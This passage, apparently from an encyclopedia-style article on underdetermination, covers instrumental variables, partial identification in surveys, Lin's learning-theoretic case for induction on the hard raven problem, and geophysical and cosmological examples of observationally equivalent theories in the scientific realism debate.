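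The instrument must affect Y only through X, and the original problem recurs because the data may not show whether it does. People might enjoy the company at the gym, so the pass could raise mood by 0.4 directly while exercise did nothing. With a suitable hidden common cause of exercise and mood, this model gives the same joint distribution of passes, exercise and mood as the model in which exercise works. Handing out more passes would not distinguish the two models.

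Instruments can also be weak. *PAC-Causal Learnability* (2025) notes that with a weak instrument, models with very different causal effects can have almost the same distribution. If the pass raised exercise by only 0.01, it would raise mood by 0.008 if exercise works and wouldn't change it if exercise doesn't work. With about 400 people, a difference of 0.4 in mood is four standard errors, but a difference of 0.008 would require about a million people to reach that level. If the pass had no effect on exercise, no number of people would be enough to tell the two hypotheses apart.

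### Reporting a range

The inquirer can report the identified set instead of a single answer, as in the HIV survey. Econometricians call this *partial identification*, and Charles Manski has done much to develop it since the late 1980s. Suppose 80 percent of the people in a survey answer, and 60 percent of those say yes, which is 48 percent of the whole sample. The share of the sample that would say yes if everyone answered is then between 48 percent, if all the people who didn't answer would have said no, and 68 percent, if they would all have said yes.

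Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, give the general formula. If a share r of the population would respond, and a share m of those would say yes, the population share lies between

mr and mr + (1 − r).

The width of this range is 1 − r, the share who would not respond, regardless of the survey's size. Contacting a million people instead of 1,000 reduces the sampling error at each end from about 3 percentage points to 0.1, but the range itself is still 20 points wide. The surveyor can narrow the range only by persuading a larger share of people to answer or by adding an assumption about those who don't.

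Horowitz and Manski (1995) state that, except in special cases, getting a single number despite nonresponse requires untestable assumptions about the missing answers, whereas getting a range does not. Assumptions of different strengths give different ranges:

| Assumption about people who don't answer | Population share saying yes |
|---|---|
| None | 48 to 68 percent |
| Between 40 and 80 percent would say yes | 56 to 64 percent |
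| They are like the people who answer | 60 percent |

A reader of such a table can see how much of a precise result comes from the data and how much from the assumption.

The range can be too wide to be useful. Dominitz and Manski discuss a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 of them, about 1.4 percent, took part. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4 percent preferred Donald Trump. The reported margin of sampling error was 2.8 points, but with no assumption about the people who didn't respond, Trump's share could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. Election polls usually come much closer to the result than such a wide range would suggest, which is evidence that nonrespondents are not so different from respondents. But a pollster who relies on that evidence assumes that the next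 election will be like past ones.

The causal example also shows how much the range depends on the assumptions. With linear effects, normal noise and no hidden common causes, each unit of exercise changes mood by either 0.8 or nothing. If hidden common causes are possible, the effect could be any number. Each unit of exercise could lower mood by 5, as long as some hidden cause of exercise also improves mood enough to produce the same data.

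### Whether the assumptions are true

An assumption is not more likely to be true because it makes a question answerable. The raven problem becomes solvable if we assume that no white raven stays hidden forever, but one still might. A researcher who adopts an assumption only because it gives an answer may therefore get a wrong answer.

This objection is weaker against some assumptions than others, because some can fail in ways the data would show. If linear effects, independent non-normal noise and no hidden common causes were all true of exercise and mood, at least one of the two remainders would be independent of the supposed cause. If neither was, the researcher would know that at least one of these assumptions was false. Shimizu and colleagues therefore recommend testing how well the model fits, while acknowledging that observational data can never completely confirm its assumptions.

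A good fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that doesn't assume linear effects can fit any data in either direction. In such a model, mood could come first, with exercise varying among people with the same mood exactly as the data show. In the non-normal example, the variation in exercise would have to shrink at extreme moods by precisely the amounts that a linear effect of exercise on mood would produce. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so one may reasonably reject the model. But the model fits the data perfectly, so rejecting it rests on a judgement about plausibility, like a prior that favours simple worlds, and more data of the same kind would not strengthen that judgement.

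Other assumptions have support from outside the data. A researcher who assigned exercise by coin toss knows that mood didn't decide who would exercise. Somebody who measured mood on Monday and exercise on Tuesday knows that Tuesday's exercise didn't affect Monday's mood. The support for these assumptions doesn't depend on whether they make the problem solvable, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

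This problem affects many applications of causal discovery, where researchers choose between methods whose assumptions they cannot check. In *Cross-validating causal discovery via leave-one-variable-out*, Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025) judge that the field has had some successes but no widely celebrated practical breakthrough after decades of work. They suggest that a major reason, perhaps the main one, is that practitioners find it hard to tell which method works. Shimizu and colleagues propose using their own method to make educated guesses that researchers then test in experiments, which can reveal mistakes caused by false assumptions.

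## Accepting failure in a negligible set of worlds

When an inquirer has no good reason to adopt an extra assumption and no way to collect different data, Lin proposes keeping the problem as it is and lowering the standard of success. No method can succeed in every world of the hard raven problem, but some succeed in almost all of them, in a precise sense of "almost all". Lin argues that the best methods infer from a run of black ravens that all ravens are black.

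### Aiming for the best achievable standard

Lin's argument has three premises:

1. Some standards of success are higher than others, and nine of them form a partial ranking.
2. The best methods for any problem achieve at least the highest standard in the ranking that some method can achieve, if there is a single highest one.
3. In the hard raven problem there is a single highest achievable standard, and only methods that generalise from black ravens achieve it.

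The third premise is a theorem, while the other two are judgements about what makes a method good. Lin calls the general view *achievabilist convergentism*.

Each of the nine standards combines a requirement about where a method succeeds with one about how it succeeds. A method's *domain* is the set of worlds in which it settles on the truth. The strictest requirement is that the domain include every world, and the weakest is that it include almost every world. The intermediate requirement is that the domain include almost every world and be *maximal*, meaning that no other method succeeds in all the same worlds and at least one more.

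A method may be required to succeed in a perfectly monotonic way, in a stable way, or in any way at all. A perfectly monotonic method gives only true answers and never withdraws one. A stable method may give false answers, but it never withdraws a true one.

In the hard raven problem, perfect monotonicity is as unattainable as success everywhere, because a method that succeeds almost everywhere must at some point output Yes, and the next raven could be white. The highest remaining standard requires a method to be stable and to succeed almost everywhere on a maximal domain.

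### What "almost everywhere" means

Lin measures how close two worlds are by how much data it takes to tell them apart. If their streams agree for the first n observations and then differ, they are close to degree n. A *neighbourhood* is the set of all worlds that fit a given answer and a given finite run of data.

A set of worlds is *nowhere dense* if every neighbourhood contains a smaller neighbourhood with no member of the set in it. A straight line in a plane is nowhere dense because every disc contains a smaller disc that the line misses. A method succeeds *almost everywhere* if, for each answer, the worlds where that answer is true and the method fails form a nowhere dense set.

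The hidden-raven worlds are nowhere dense among the worlds where the answer is No. Suppose the inquirer has seen ten black ravens. The No worlds that fit these data and in which the next raven seen is white form a smaller neighbourhood that contains no hidden-raven worlds. The same reasoning works after any other data, so a method can fail in every hidden-raven world and still succeed almost everywhere. It can't fail in every Yes world and still do so, because the Yes worlds fill every neighbourhood of Yes worlds.

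### Comparing methods for the hard raven problem

Lin's inquirer also records things that are not ravens, so there are many Yes worlds with different streams. The table shows where four methods succeed.

| Method | Yes worlds | No worlds where a nonblack raven appears | No worlds where none ever appears | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive: Yes until a nonblack raven appears, then No | All | All | None | None |
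| Sceptical: suspend judgement until a nonblack raven appears, then No | None | All | None | Almost everywhere, maximal domain |
| Counterinductive: always No | None | All | All | Almost everywhere |
| Occasionally counterinductive: No while every observation is a black raven, otherwise the inductive rule | All but one | All | One | Stability |

Lin uses the last method to show that success almost everywhere isn't enough to rule out counterinduction. The only Yes world the method fails in is the one where the inquirer sees nothing but black ravens, and a single world is nowhere dense among the Yes worlds. But the method is unstable, since it switches from No to Yes if the inquirer sees five black ravens and then a pigeon, even in a world where No is true because a white raven comes next.

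Lin proves that any method that meets the highest achievable standard never says No before a nonblack raven appears, and settles on Yes in every stream without one.

The first property holds for much the same reason as in the easy raven problem. A method that outputs No too early must later switch to Yes on some longer run without a nonblack raven, so it withdraws a true answer in some No worlds. Here a method that succeeds almost everywhere must still make the switch, because it can't fail throughout a neighbourhood of Yes worlds.

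The second property follows from the first. A method that never outputs No before a nonblack raven appears must fail in every hidden-raven world. The inductive rule succeeds in all the other worlds, so a method that also failed in a Yes world would not have a maximal domain.

This last step requires the maximal domain. Suppose a method suspends judgement as long as every observation is a black raven, and otherwise follows the inductive rule. It is stable and succeeds almost everywhere, but it never reaches a conclusion if the inquirer sees only black ravens.

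### Which priors meet the standard

Lin proves a similar theorem about Bayesian priors. A prior succeeds in a world if the probability of the true answer approaches one as data accumulate. It is stable if, once the true answer has a probability above one half, that probability approaches one without ever falling. As long as the data contain no nonblack raven, a prior that meets the highest achievable standard never gives No a probability above one half. If no such raven ever appears, the probability of Yes approaches one.

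This gives Bayesians a reason to prefer inductive priors that doesn't depend on neutrality or personal judgement. But it rules out more than sceptical and counterinductive priors. The probability of Yes can approach one only if hidden ravens start with a probability of zero, so even someone who starts with seemingly sensible odds of 99 to 1 against them doesn't meet the standard.

The theorem also restricts what inquirers may believe after only a few observations. Suppose an inquirer who observes only ravens gives Yes a probability of 0.3 and rules out hidden ravens. Half of the remaining 0.7 goes to the first raven being nonblack, a quarter to the second being the first nonblack one, and so on. The probability of No is 0.54 after one black raven and 0.37 after two. If the third raven is white, No is true, but the inquirer's probability for it had fallen from above one half to below, so the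 prior is unstable. Lin allows thresholds for high probability other than one half, and this prior would pass with a threshold of 0.9.

### Two measurements of Avogadro's number

Lin (2024), in *Scientific Realism vs. Anti-Realism*, applies the same reasoning to the existence of atoms. Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen gas. Albert Einstein showed that if matter consists of atoms, molecules in a liquid will knock pollen particles about at random, and

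mean squared displacement = (c/N) × time,

where c depends only on things one can observe. The physicist Jean Perrin used atomic theory to derive a formula for how the density of particles suspended in a liquid falls with height:

density = e^(−c′ × N × height),

where c′ is also observable. Each formula gives a way to measure N. If atomic theory is true, the two values must be equal. If it is false, they are just two constants, N and N′, which may or may not be equal.

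In Lin's simplified model, the worlds without atoms form a plane, with one point for every pair of values of N and N′. The worlds with atoms form a line above the plane's diagonal, where N = N′. Measurements give an interval for each value that always contains the true value and keeps shrinking, but never to a single point. For example, N might lie between 6.0 and 6.4 and N′ between 6.2 and 6.6, both times 10²³. These intervals overlap, so there could be atoms. If they later shrink to 6.0–6.1 and 6.3–6.4, they no longer overlap, so atomic theory is false.

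Every world with atoms has a counterpart on the plane's diagonal, where there are no atoms and the two values are equal by coincidence. Since the measurements can be the same in both, no method succeeds everywhere. The highest achievable standard is again to be stable and succeed almost everywhere on a maximal domain.

If a stable method outputs "no atoms" while the intervals overlap, it can never withdraw that answer, because any narrower intervals also fit worlds without atoms, where the answer is true. The method therefore fails in every world with atoms that the original intervals allow. These worlds form a segment of the line, which is not negligible. A method that suspends judgement while the intervals overlap is worse, because it fails on the entire line. But a method that outputs "atoms" while they overlap fails only on the diagonal of the plane, which is negligible. Lin concludes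 that only methods that favour atoms in this way meet the standard.

The proof relies on two principles that four common geometrical definitions of "almost everywhere" share. First, a set covers almost everywhere only if it comes arbitrarily close to every point. Second, a set that misses only a lower-dimensional part, such as a line in a plane, still covers almost everywhere. Lin acknowledges that the result covers a single case and that the model is simplistic. In particular, real measurements contain random errors, so an interval may miss the true value.

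### Causal structure without faithfulness

Lin first used this approach for causal inference. Lin (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, gives an example with three yes-or-no variables. Suppose they record whether people work nights, drink coffee and sleep badly:

| Group | Share of all people | Share of the group who sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Works nights, drinks coffee | 10% | 50% |
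| Works nights, no coffee | 40% | 75% |
| Works days, drinks coffee | 40% | 87.5% |
| Works days, no coffee | 10% | 0% |

Overall, 70 percent of night workers sleep badly, and so do 70 percent of day workers. One explanation is that night work and bad sleep each affect whether people drink coffee, but neither affects the other. Another is that night work affects both coffee drinking and sleep, coffee affects sleep, and the direct effect of night work on sleep exactly cancels its effect through coffee. Banning coffee would leave the share who sleep badly at 70 percent under the first explanation, but lower it to 37.5 percent under the second.

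The faithfulness assumption rules out the second explanation because of the exact cancellation. The usual defence is that such cancellations are negligible. Call the first three percentages in the last column p₁, p₂ and p₃, and let them vary while everything else in the table stays the same. The worlds where coffee affects sleep then form a cube. The effects cancel only where

p₃ = p₁/4 + p₂,

which is a flat slice through the cube with no volume. If coffee doesn't affect sleep, only combinations on this slice are possible.

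Lin objects that many other assumptions also rule out only negligible sets. For instance, a researcher could keep the cancelling world in the table but rule out all other cancelling worlds, as well as the world with the same percentages in which coffee has no effect. This would also make the question answerable, so negligibility alone can't explain why researchers should assume faithfulness.

Lin therefore adds a requirement called *adherent local uniformity*. Wherever a method succeeds, it must also succeed in all sufficiently similar worlds with the same causal structure, and one sample size must be enough to keep the risk of error low in all of them. A method based on the contrived assumption fails this requirement because it is wrong in worlds arbitrarily close to the cancelling world in the table.

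More generally, any method that is locally uniform and succeeds almost everywhere must fail in every cancelling world. The proof supposes that it succeeds in one:

1. The method then succeeds in all sufficiently similar worlds where coffee affects sleep.
2. Since the method succeeds almost everywhere, it also succeeds in some world where coffee has no effect and the percentages are almost the same as in the original world.
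3. A cancelling world with exactly the same percentages as this second world has the same distribution, so there the method converges to "coffee has no effect", which is false.
4. But this cancelling world is similar enough to the original one for the method to have to succeed in it, which is a contradiction.

Researchers who want the best achievable standard must therefore proceed as if effects never cancelled in this way, but they don't have to believe it. *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (Lin and Zhang, 2020) extends the result to any finite set of categorical variables, when the question is which Markov equivalence class contains the true structure. A method that achieves the best standard must succeed in every faithful world, so it must fail in every unfaithful world that has the same distribution as a faithful one.

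Lin and Zhang also work out where the best methods succeed or fail in the remaining worlds. They call a structure *minimal* if no other structure explains all the independences it does and at least one more that actually holds. The best methods must fail wherever the true structure is not minimal, and must succeed wherever it is minimal and every other minimal structure belongs to the same equivalence class. In all other worlds, they may succeed or fail.

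### Negligible sets can be probable

A nowhere dense set can still be more likely than not. Suppose nonblack ravens exist but get better at avoiding the inquirer. The chance that the first raven seen is nonblack is 1/4, the chance for the second is 1/8, for the third 1/16, and so on, independently. A nonblack raven could still appear at any stage, so the streams without one are nowhere dense. Yet the chance of never seeing one is

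3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.58.

Exact cancellation can be common too, since some systems, such as thermostats, exist to produce it.

Lin agrees that we shouldn't ignore worlds just because they form a negligible set. Each world on its own is negligible, so that policy would lead us to ignore every world. Lin claims instead that a method must fail in the hidden-raven worlds to meet the highest achievable standard.

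In *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, an earlier draft, Lin and Zhang (2018) explain that they chose a topological definition of "almost everywhere" because it works better with local uniformity, which is also topological. That is a good mathematical reason, but it has no bearing on how likely the excluded worlds are. The actual world may be one of them, and if it is, an inquirer who follows the inductive rule will be wrong forever.

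The sceptical method avoids that error and is perfectly monotonic, since every answer it gives is true. This doesn't help it in Lin's ranking, because all nine standards require success at least almost everywhere. Someone who cares more about avoiding error than about finding the truth could therefore reject the first premise. Lin also expects resistance from people who think no standard below success everywhere is worth pursuing, and suggests that this may be one of the deepest disagreements between those who believe in atoms and those who don't.

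### How the question and the topology affect the verdict

The argument can also support belief in hidden ravens if the inquirer asks a different question. Suppose the question is "Are there nonblack ravens, all of which will stay out of my sight forever?" The answer is yes in the hidden-raven worlds and no in all the others. This problem has the same mathematical form as the hard raven problem, with the hidden-raven worlds and the all-black worlds exchanged. By Lin's theorem, an inquirer using the best methods will answer yes as long as no nonblack raven appears. An inquirer who asks both questions and uses the best methods for each will conclude both that all ravens are black and that some are not.

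Lin holds that learning theory recommends methods only for a given problem, so the two recommendations don't formally conflict. But the inquirer still has to decide which question to ask, and the data can't help with that choice.

The verdict also changes if one counts failures across all worlds together instead of separately for each answer. The streams without a nonblack raven then together form a negligible set, so the method that always outputs No succeeds almost everywhere. That method is also stable and has a maximal domain. Lin replies that if both ways of counting are reasonable, a method should meet both standards when it can. The inductive rule meets both, while the method that always outputs No meets only one.

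Lin measures closeness differently in the atomism paper, where worlds with atoms are far from worlds without them, even if the data are the same. This prevents the reversal that occurs with the ravens. Suppose the question is whether N and N′ are exactly equal although there are no atoms. A method that outputs yes while the intervals overlap fails in every world with atoms. These worlds are not close to any others, so the failure isn't negligible.

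But closeness then depends on more than data, because one must judge that a world where N and N′ are equal by coincidence is more like other atomless worlds than like the world with atoms that gives the same measurements. Lin finds this intuitive. If someone instead treated the coincidence worlds as a separate kind, failing in them would no longer be negligible, and no method would succeed almost everywhere. Lin and Zhang changed their own measure in a similar way. Their draft compares worlds only by their probability distributions, while the published version adds a distance between causal structures, which they credit to a suggestion by Kelly.

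### When two rivals allow exactly the same streams

The approach cannot help if two rival hypotheses, A and B, allow exactly the same data streams. Measure closeness by data, separately for each answer, and suppose that some method succeeds almost everywhere under both:

1. The method's failures under A are nowhere dense. So there is a finite run of data E such that, if A is true, the method succeeds on every allowed stream that begins with E.
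2. Its failures under B are nowhere dense among the same streams. So E has some longer continuation E′ such that, if B is true, the method succeeds on every allowed stream that begins with E′.
3. Take any allowed stream that begins with E′. The method must settle on A if A is true and on B if B is true.
4. But its outputs on this stream are the same in both cases, so it can't do both.

The hard raven problem avoids this result because "all ravens are black" allows only some of the streams that its denial allows. Lin calls a hypothesis simpler than another if it fits strictly fewer finite runs of data, and proves that a method that succeeds almost everywhere is stable exactly when it follows a version of Ockham's razor. Such a method never accepts a hypothesis while a simpler one still fits the data, and never drops an accepted hypothesis until the data refute it. If two hypotheses allow the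 same streams, neither is simpler, so the razor does not favour either.

Lin illustrates the limit with the *very hard raven problem*, which splits the answer No into "some ravens are nonblack, but the inquirer will never observe one" and "the inquirer will observe a nonblack raven". The first answer allows the same data streams as "all ravens are black", so no method succeeds almost everywhere. Yet the possible worlds and the data are the same as in the hard raven problem, and only the question is more detailed.

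Lin replies that the very hard problem includes the challenge of a sceptic about the external world, which learning theory was never meant to answer. A good separate reply to that sceptic, if there is one, could supplement learning theory. Lin maintains that someone who tackles the hard raven problem should still use induction.

A similar proof applies when two statistical hypotheses allow the same probability distributions. With linear effects and normal noise, "exercise affects mood" and "mood affects exercise" allow the same joint distributions. A method that failed only on a nowhere dense set of distributions under each hypothesis would succeed under both hypotheses on some distribution, which is impossible. Lin and Zhang's theorem therefore doesn't help a doctor who needs to know the direction of the effect, because both directions belong to the same Markov equivalence class.

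## Whether shared data undermine belief in scientific theories

Scientists believe in a great deal that nobody has seen, such as the Earth's core. *Scientific realists* hold that when a theory predicts well, its success gives us some reason to think that the theory is true, including what it implies about unseen things. Belot sets out an argument against this view in three steps:

1. Many scientific theories, perhaps most, have rivals that fit all possible data equally well.
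2. Evidence gives us no reason to believe one of two such theories rather than the other.
3. So we should have little confidence in even our best theories.

Belot observes that philosophers usually state this argument only to reject it. Some deny the first premise and some the second.

The argument's first premise requires rivals that share every observational consequence. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, points out that this is a much stronger relation than fitting the data collected so far. The French physicist Pierre Duhem showed only that one can always produce a rival of the weaker kind.

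### Gravity outside a planet

One real example comes from geophysics. Isaac Newton showed that a uniform solid ball and a hollow shell of the same mass have the same gravitational field outside. At a distance r from the centre, each pulls on a kilogram with a force of

GM/r²,

where G is a constant and M is the total mass.

Suppose one planet has a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre throughout, which is about the Earth's average. Another planet of the same size has a spherical hole at its centre, half as wide as the planet. The hole takes up one eighth of the volume, so if the rest has a density of 5.5 × 8/7, or about 6.3, the planets have the same mass. Tracking a satellite's orbit forever would not show which of the two planets it was circling.

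George Stokes observed in 1867 that for any arrangement of mass inside the Earth, and any region of the interior, some other arrangement leaves that region empty and has the same external gravitational field. For example, if the region is a ball of uniform rock, its mass can be spread in a thin layer around the hole, and by Newton's result the field farther out stays the same.

Other ways of studying the interior don't all have this problem. Belot, in *Down to Earth Underdetermination*, compares three of them.

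| Method | What researchers measure | Would complete measurements determine the interior? |
|---|---|---|
| Gravimetry | The gravitational field at the surface | No |
| Neutrino tomography | The share of neutrinos absorbed between each pair of points on the surface | Yes, for the density of the matter that absorbs them |
| Travel-time tomography | The time that seismic waves take between points on the surface | For some possible interiors but not for others |

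With a finite number of measurements, all three leave many possible interiors.

### How the GRACE satellites give useful answers

Researchers still learn a lot from gravity. For fifteen years, the two satellites of the Gravity Recovery and Climate Experiment (GRACE) measured the Earth's field from about 500 kilometres up, precisely enough to track changes in glaciers from month to month. In outline, the method is as follows:

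1. Fit a smooth model of the whole field to each month's measurements.
2. Compare the models for different months to see how the field has changed.
3. Assume that the mass that moved was at the Earth's surface.
4. Attribute most of the movement to water and ice.

The third step removes the underdetermination. Many arrangements of mass throughout a ball produce the same external field, but only one arrangement confined to the ball's surface does. The assumption that the mass is confined to the surface comes from knowledge of the Earth, where water and ice move far more in a month than deep rock does.

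Over the southern part of Hudson Bay, the gravitational field has been growing stronger, and extra water accounts for only a small part of the increase. The land there is still rising after the last ice sheet melted. The evidence for this is independent of satellites. A survey from 1896 drew on driftwood on raised beaches, the origins of Cree place names, and changes in which routes dog teams could use in winter. Geophysicists have several models of the rebound that assume different viscosities in the Earth's mantle, and they can use the GRACE data to test these models against each other.

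Belot concludes that researchers overcome underdetermination in practice by using well-supported results from other parts of science. They need such results even where complete data would settle the question. In theory, X-rays from infinitely many directions would determine the density everywhere in a person's head, but any finite set of X-rays is consistent with any chosen part of the head being empty. Medical scanners work because their designers assume that density doesn't vary wildly over tiny distances.

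A problem that is unsolvable on its own may therefore be solvable with everything else that scientists know, though perhaps not always. Belot suggests that nobody could examine the inside of a newly formed neutron star directly, since it is so hot that even neutrinos don't pass straight through it. Whether its gravitational waves would reveal its structure is an open question.

### The shape of space

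It is harder to see how outside knowledge could reveal the overall shape of space. Space might be infinite, or it might close on itself, so that a traveller who kept going straight would eventually return to the starting point.

Glymour's *Indistinguishable Space-Times and the Fundamental Group* (1977) described a space that closes up in one direction, like the surface of a cylinder. Light from a star could reach an observatory by going either way round, with any number of extra turns. Newtonian astronomers could discover that space closes up in this way, because they would see many images of the same star, fainter the farther the light had travelled. But in general relativity, space can expand so fast that light never gets all the way round.

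Malament gave a simple example in the same year, with only one dimension of space. Each place has a fixed label x, and at time t the distance between neighbouring places is proportional to

cosh t = (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2.

Space therefore shrinks until t = 0 and then expands. A ray of light passes labels at a rate of 1/cosh t, so even light that travels forever covers a range of only π.

Suppose the labels run along an infinite line in one universe and around a circle of length 2π in another. A star on the circle that is 2 units away in one direction is about 4.3 units away in the other (2π − 2). Light can never cover 4.3 units, so the observer sees at most one image of the star, just as on the line. Even an immortal observer could receive the same signals in both universes, and would never learn whether space is infinite.

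These two worlds produce the same data stream, and both fit general relativity. Malament points out that the observer therefore can't determine the shape of space even while accepting the best available theories. Belot argues that we are in a similar position. Our universe appears to be very large, and if its expansion continues to accelerate, signals from some regions will never reach us. Under reasonable assumptions, an immortal observer whose measurements have finite precision couldn't determine the shape of space.

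### A theorem about almost every spacetime

Malament also conjectured that nearly every spacetime has a rival that its observers can't rule out. Manchak (2009), in *Can we know the global structure of spacetime?*, proved this. An event's *past* consists of everything that could have sent a slower-than-light signal to it. One spacetime is *observationally indistinguishable* from another, in Manchak's sense, if for every event in the first, some event in the second has a past with exactly the same geometry. The construction, which Malament had sketched, resembles hanging out washing on a line:

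1. Choose a sequence of events whose pasts together cover the whole spacetime.
2. Make a copy of the spacetime for each of these events, and cut a slit in it outside that event's past.
3. Use the slits to join the copies into an endless chain, with further copies as links between them.

The past of every event in the original spacetime lies within one of the chosen pasts, so it appears intact somewhere in the chain. Any small region of the chain also matches a small region of the original, so if the original obeys Einstein's equation, or any other purely local law, the chain does too. The theorem covers every spacetime except those in which somebody could observe all of spacetime from a single point, and these allow travel into one's own past.

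Manchak's relation is weaker than sharing a data stream, because it compares what observers could have seen by a particular moment. In the flat spacetime of special relativity, an immortal observer would eventually receive signals from everywhere. Malament notes that this spacetime has no rival that matches it over such an observer's whole life. Manchak's theorem still applies to it, so the underdetermination there is only local in Kelly's sense, whereas it is global in the example with the line and the circle.

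*Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (Linford 2026) applies results of this kind to whether the universe had a beginning. A beginning requires at least that the past is finite everywhere and that all observers can agree on which direction is the past. Manchak proved in 2016 that every spacetime is indistinguishable, in this weaker sense, from one that has no such common ordering of time. So no observer in a universe with a beginning could establish from observations alone that it had one.

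One objection is that no physicist would take such rivals seriously. *Observations and predictions from past lightcones* (2021) notes that Manchak's chain contains infinitely many holes. Belot agrees that many scientists would dismiss these spacetimes as sceptical nightmares, and relies instead on examples like the shape of our own universe. Linford responds by constructing less peculiar rivals for a standard class of expanding, dust-filled universes. These rivals satisfy Einstein's equation and the usual conditions on matter and energy.

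Cosmologists could exclude many rivals by assuming that the universe is much the same everywhere. Glymour showed that such an assumption narrows the possibilities, in some cases to one. Linford replies that this argument assumes one fact about the whole universe to infer another. Many cosmologists explain the uniformity we see by *inflation*, a very rapid early expansion of a small region. This explanation gives no reason to expect the same uniformity far outside that region. *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) commends John Norton's conclusion that we prefer reasonable spacetimes to contrived ones but can't justify the preference.

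### Absolute velocity and one theory in two notations

Van Fraassen drew a well-known example from Newton's own physics in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed in absolute space and thought that the universe as a whole was at rest in it. Suppose instead that everything has an extra constant velocity v, so that a body at position x(t) is really at

x(t) + vt.

The distances between bodies are the same as before, and so are their accelerations. Newton's laws of motion and gravity involve only distances, accelerations and masses, so they predict the same observations for every value of v.

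One reply is that these aren't different theories. W. V. O. Quine gave an extreme example in 1975. If somebody exchanged the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics, the new textbooks would seem to contradict the old ones, but they would describe the same world in different words. Magnus (2010) calls this the "identical rivals" response and discusses Norton's argument that it is always appropriate by default. Norton argues that if a short proof can show that two theories are equivalent, they must be so similar in structure that they may well be one theory in two notations.

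This reply is plausible for absolute velocity, since physicists can drop absolute rest and keep the rest of Newton's mechanics. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* warn that there is no general guarantee that one can remove the surplus this way. The reply also fails for the planets, even though Newton's proof is short. A solid planet and one with a huge hole in it differ in more than notation, because somebody who drilled into both would notice the difference. Finite and infinite universes also differ in more than notation.

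### New instruments and new theories

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin attacked both premises in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, their case against the first begins with three familiar points: what people can observe changes as instruments improve, theories yield predictions only together with further assumptions called auxiliary hypotheses, and scientists revise those assumptions over time. Two theories that are currently equivalent may therefore become distinguishable later.

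Newton's theory with an absolute velocity of zero and his theory with some other velocity make the same predictions about falling bodies, so no experiment on falling bodies could reveal the Earth's absolute velocity. But many nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled at a fixed speed through an ether. If the ether was at absolute rest, the two versions of Newton's theory made different predictions about light, and an experiment with light could have revealed the Earth's absolute velocity. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether in 1887 and didn't find it.

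Defenders of the first premise have two replies. They can compare whole systems of belief, including all auxiliary hypotheses, instead of single theories. Or they can accept that the rivals change, and argue that belief in a theory is still undermined if the theory has some equivalent rival at any given time.

A third reply is that some limits on observation come from physics, not technology. A better telescope can't receive light that will never arrive. Such a telescope might help if general relativity turned out to be false, but then scientists would have lost the theory they were trying to defend. Laudan and Leplin accept that there can be good reason to think a particular theory has equivalent rivals, and deny only that every theory must have them.

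### Recipes for making rivals

André Kukla replied with recipes that produce an equivalent rival for any theory T:

- Everything that T implies about observable things is true, but T itself is false.
- The world behaves as T predicts whenever somebody is observing it, and differently at other times.
- Powerful beings manipulate our experience so that T appears to be true.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford answers that these rivals are versions of Descartes's deceiving demon. They threaten the belief that there is milk in the fridge as much as the belief in electrons, so they don't create a special problem for science. Stanford also rejects rivals like van Fraassen's, which add to a theory a claim that, according to the theory itself, we could never check. Sensible scientists would leave out the added claim, and even if one of these rivals were true, most of what the scientists believed would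 still be true.

The hidden white raven resembles Kukla's second recipe, so Stanford's answer also raises the question of whether to admit the hidden-raven world as a possibility in the hard raven problem. The proof that no method solves the problem gives no reason to admit it.

Stanford thinks there is a better argument for doubting our theories, one that doesn't need equivalent rivals. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence just as well and later replaced their theories. When Newton's mechanics was dominant, for example, nobody had conceived of the theory that replaced it. Today's theories probably have such alternatives too. Later evidence could distinguish these alternatives from current theories, so the argument is about what scientists have imagined and tested so far, and would apply even if no two theories shared all their data.

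### Who has to prove what

According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers of science won't give up a theory merely because an equivalent rival might exist. They want to see the rival first, and they note that the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics. John Earman replied in 1993 that a few good examples are enough reason to suspect that only a lack of imagination keeps us from finding more.

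Belot goes further and argues that realists have the burden of proof. In an *inverse problem*, one works back from measurements to the state of the system measured, as in gravimetry. Science as a whole resembles one enormous inverse problem, in which people try to work back from all the observations they will ever make to what the world is like. Complicated inverse problems often lack a unique solution. Belot finds some specialists who come close to saying that most complicated inverse problems lack one, and none who come close to saying the opposite. It would therefore be rash to assume that the largest and least understood inverse problem has only one solution.

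This is a reason to be cautious about denying the first premise, but it is far from enough to establish the premise. Belot admits that nobody knows how to define the set of all possible theories, and that there is no general theory of inverse problems. In the well-understood examples, researchers already know the laws and are trying to find the state of one object. In gravimetry, for instance, they assume the law of gravity. Some realists therefore reply that such examples show that we can't learn certain particular facts, but don't undermine belief in theories.

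Belot doubts that realists can stop there. Realists often complain that van Fraassen draws an artificial line by recommending belief only in what a theory implies about observable things, because scientists reason in the same way about observable and unobservable things. The same complaint applies to a line between questions that complete data would settle and those they wouldn't. Geophysics textbooks mention the difference but give researchers much the same advice in both cases.

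### Whether evidence can favour one of two equivalent theories

Laudan and Leplin dispute the second premise. They argue that two theories with the same observational consequences can differ in how well the evidence supports them. One of them may follow from a broader theory that has passed other tests. For example, a well-tested theory of how rock behaves under pressure might imply that a cavity thousands of kilometres wide would collapse. Laboratory experiments on rock would then count against a hollow Earth, even though it can have the same gravity as a solid one.

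This works well when the theories share only one kind of data. But the laboratory results are data too. A defender of the hollow Earth could say that rock behaves as it does in the laboratory everywhere except around the cavity. This new theory fits both the gravity measurements and the experiments, but it makes an exception for no reason, and that counts against it.

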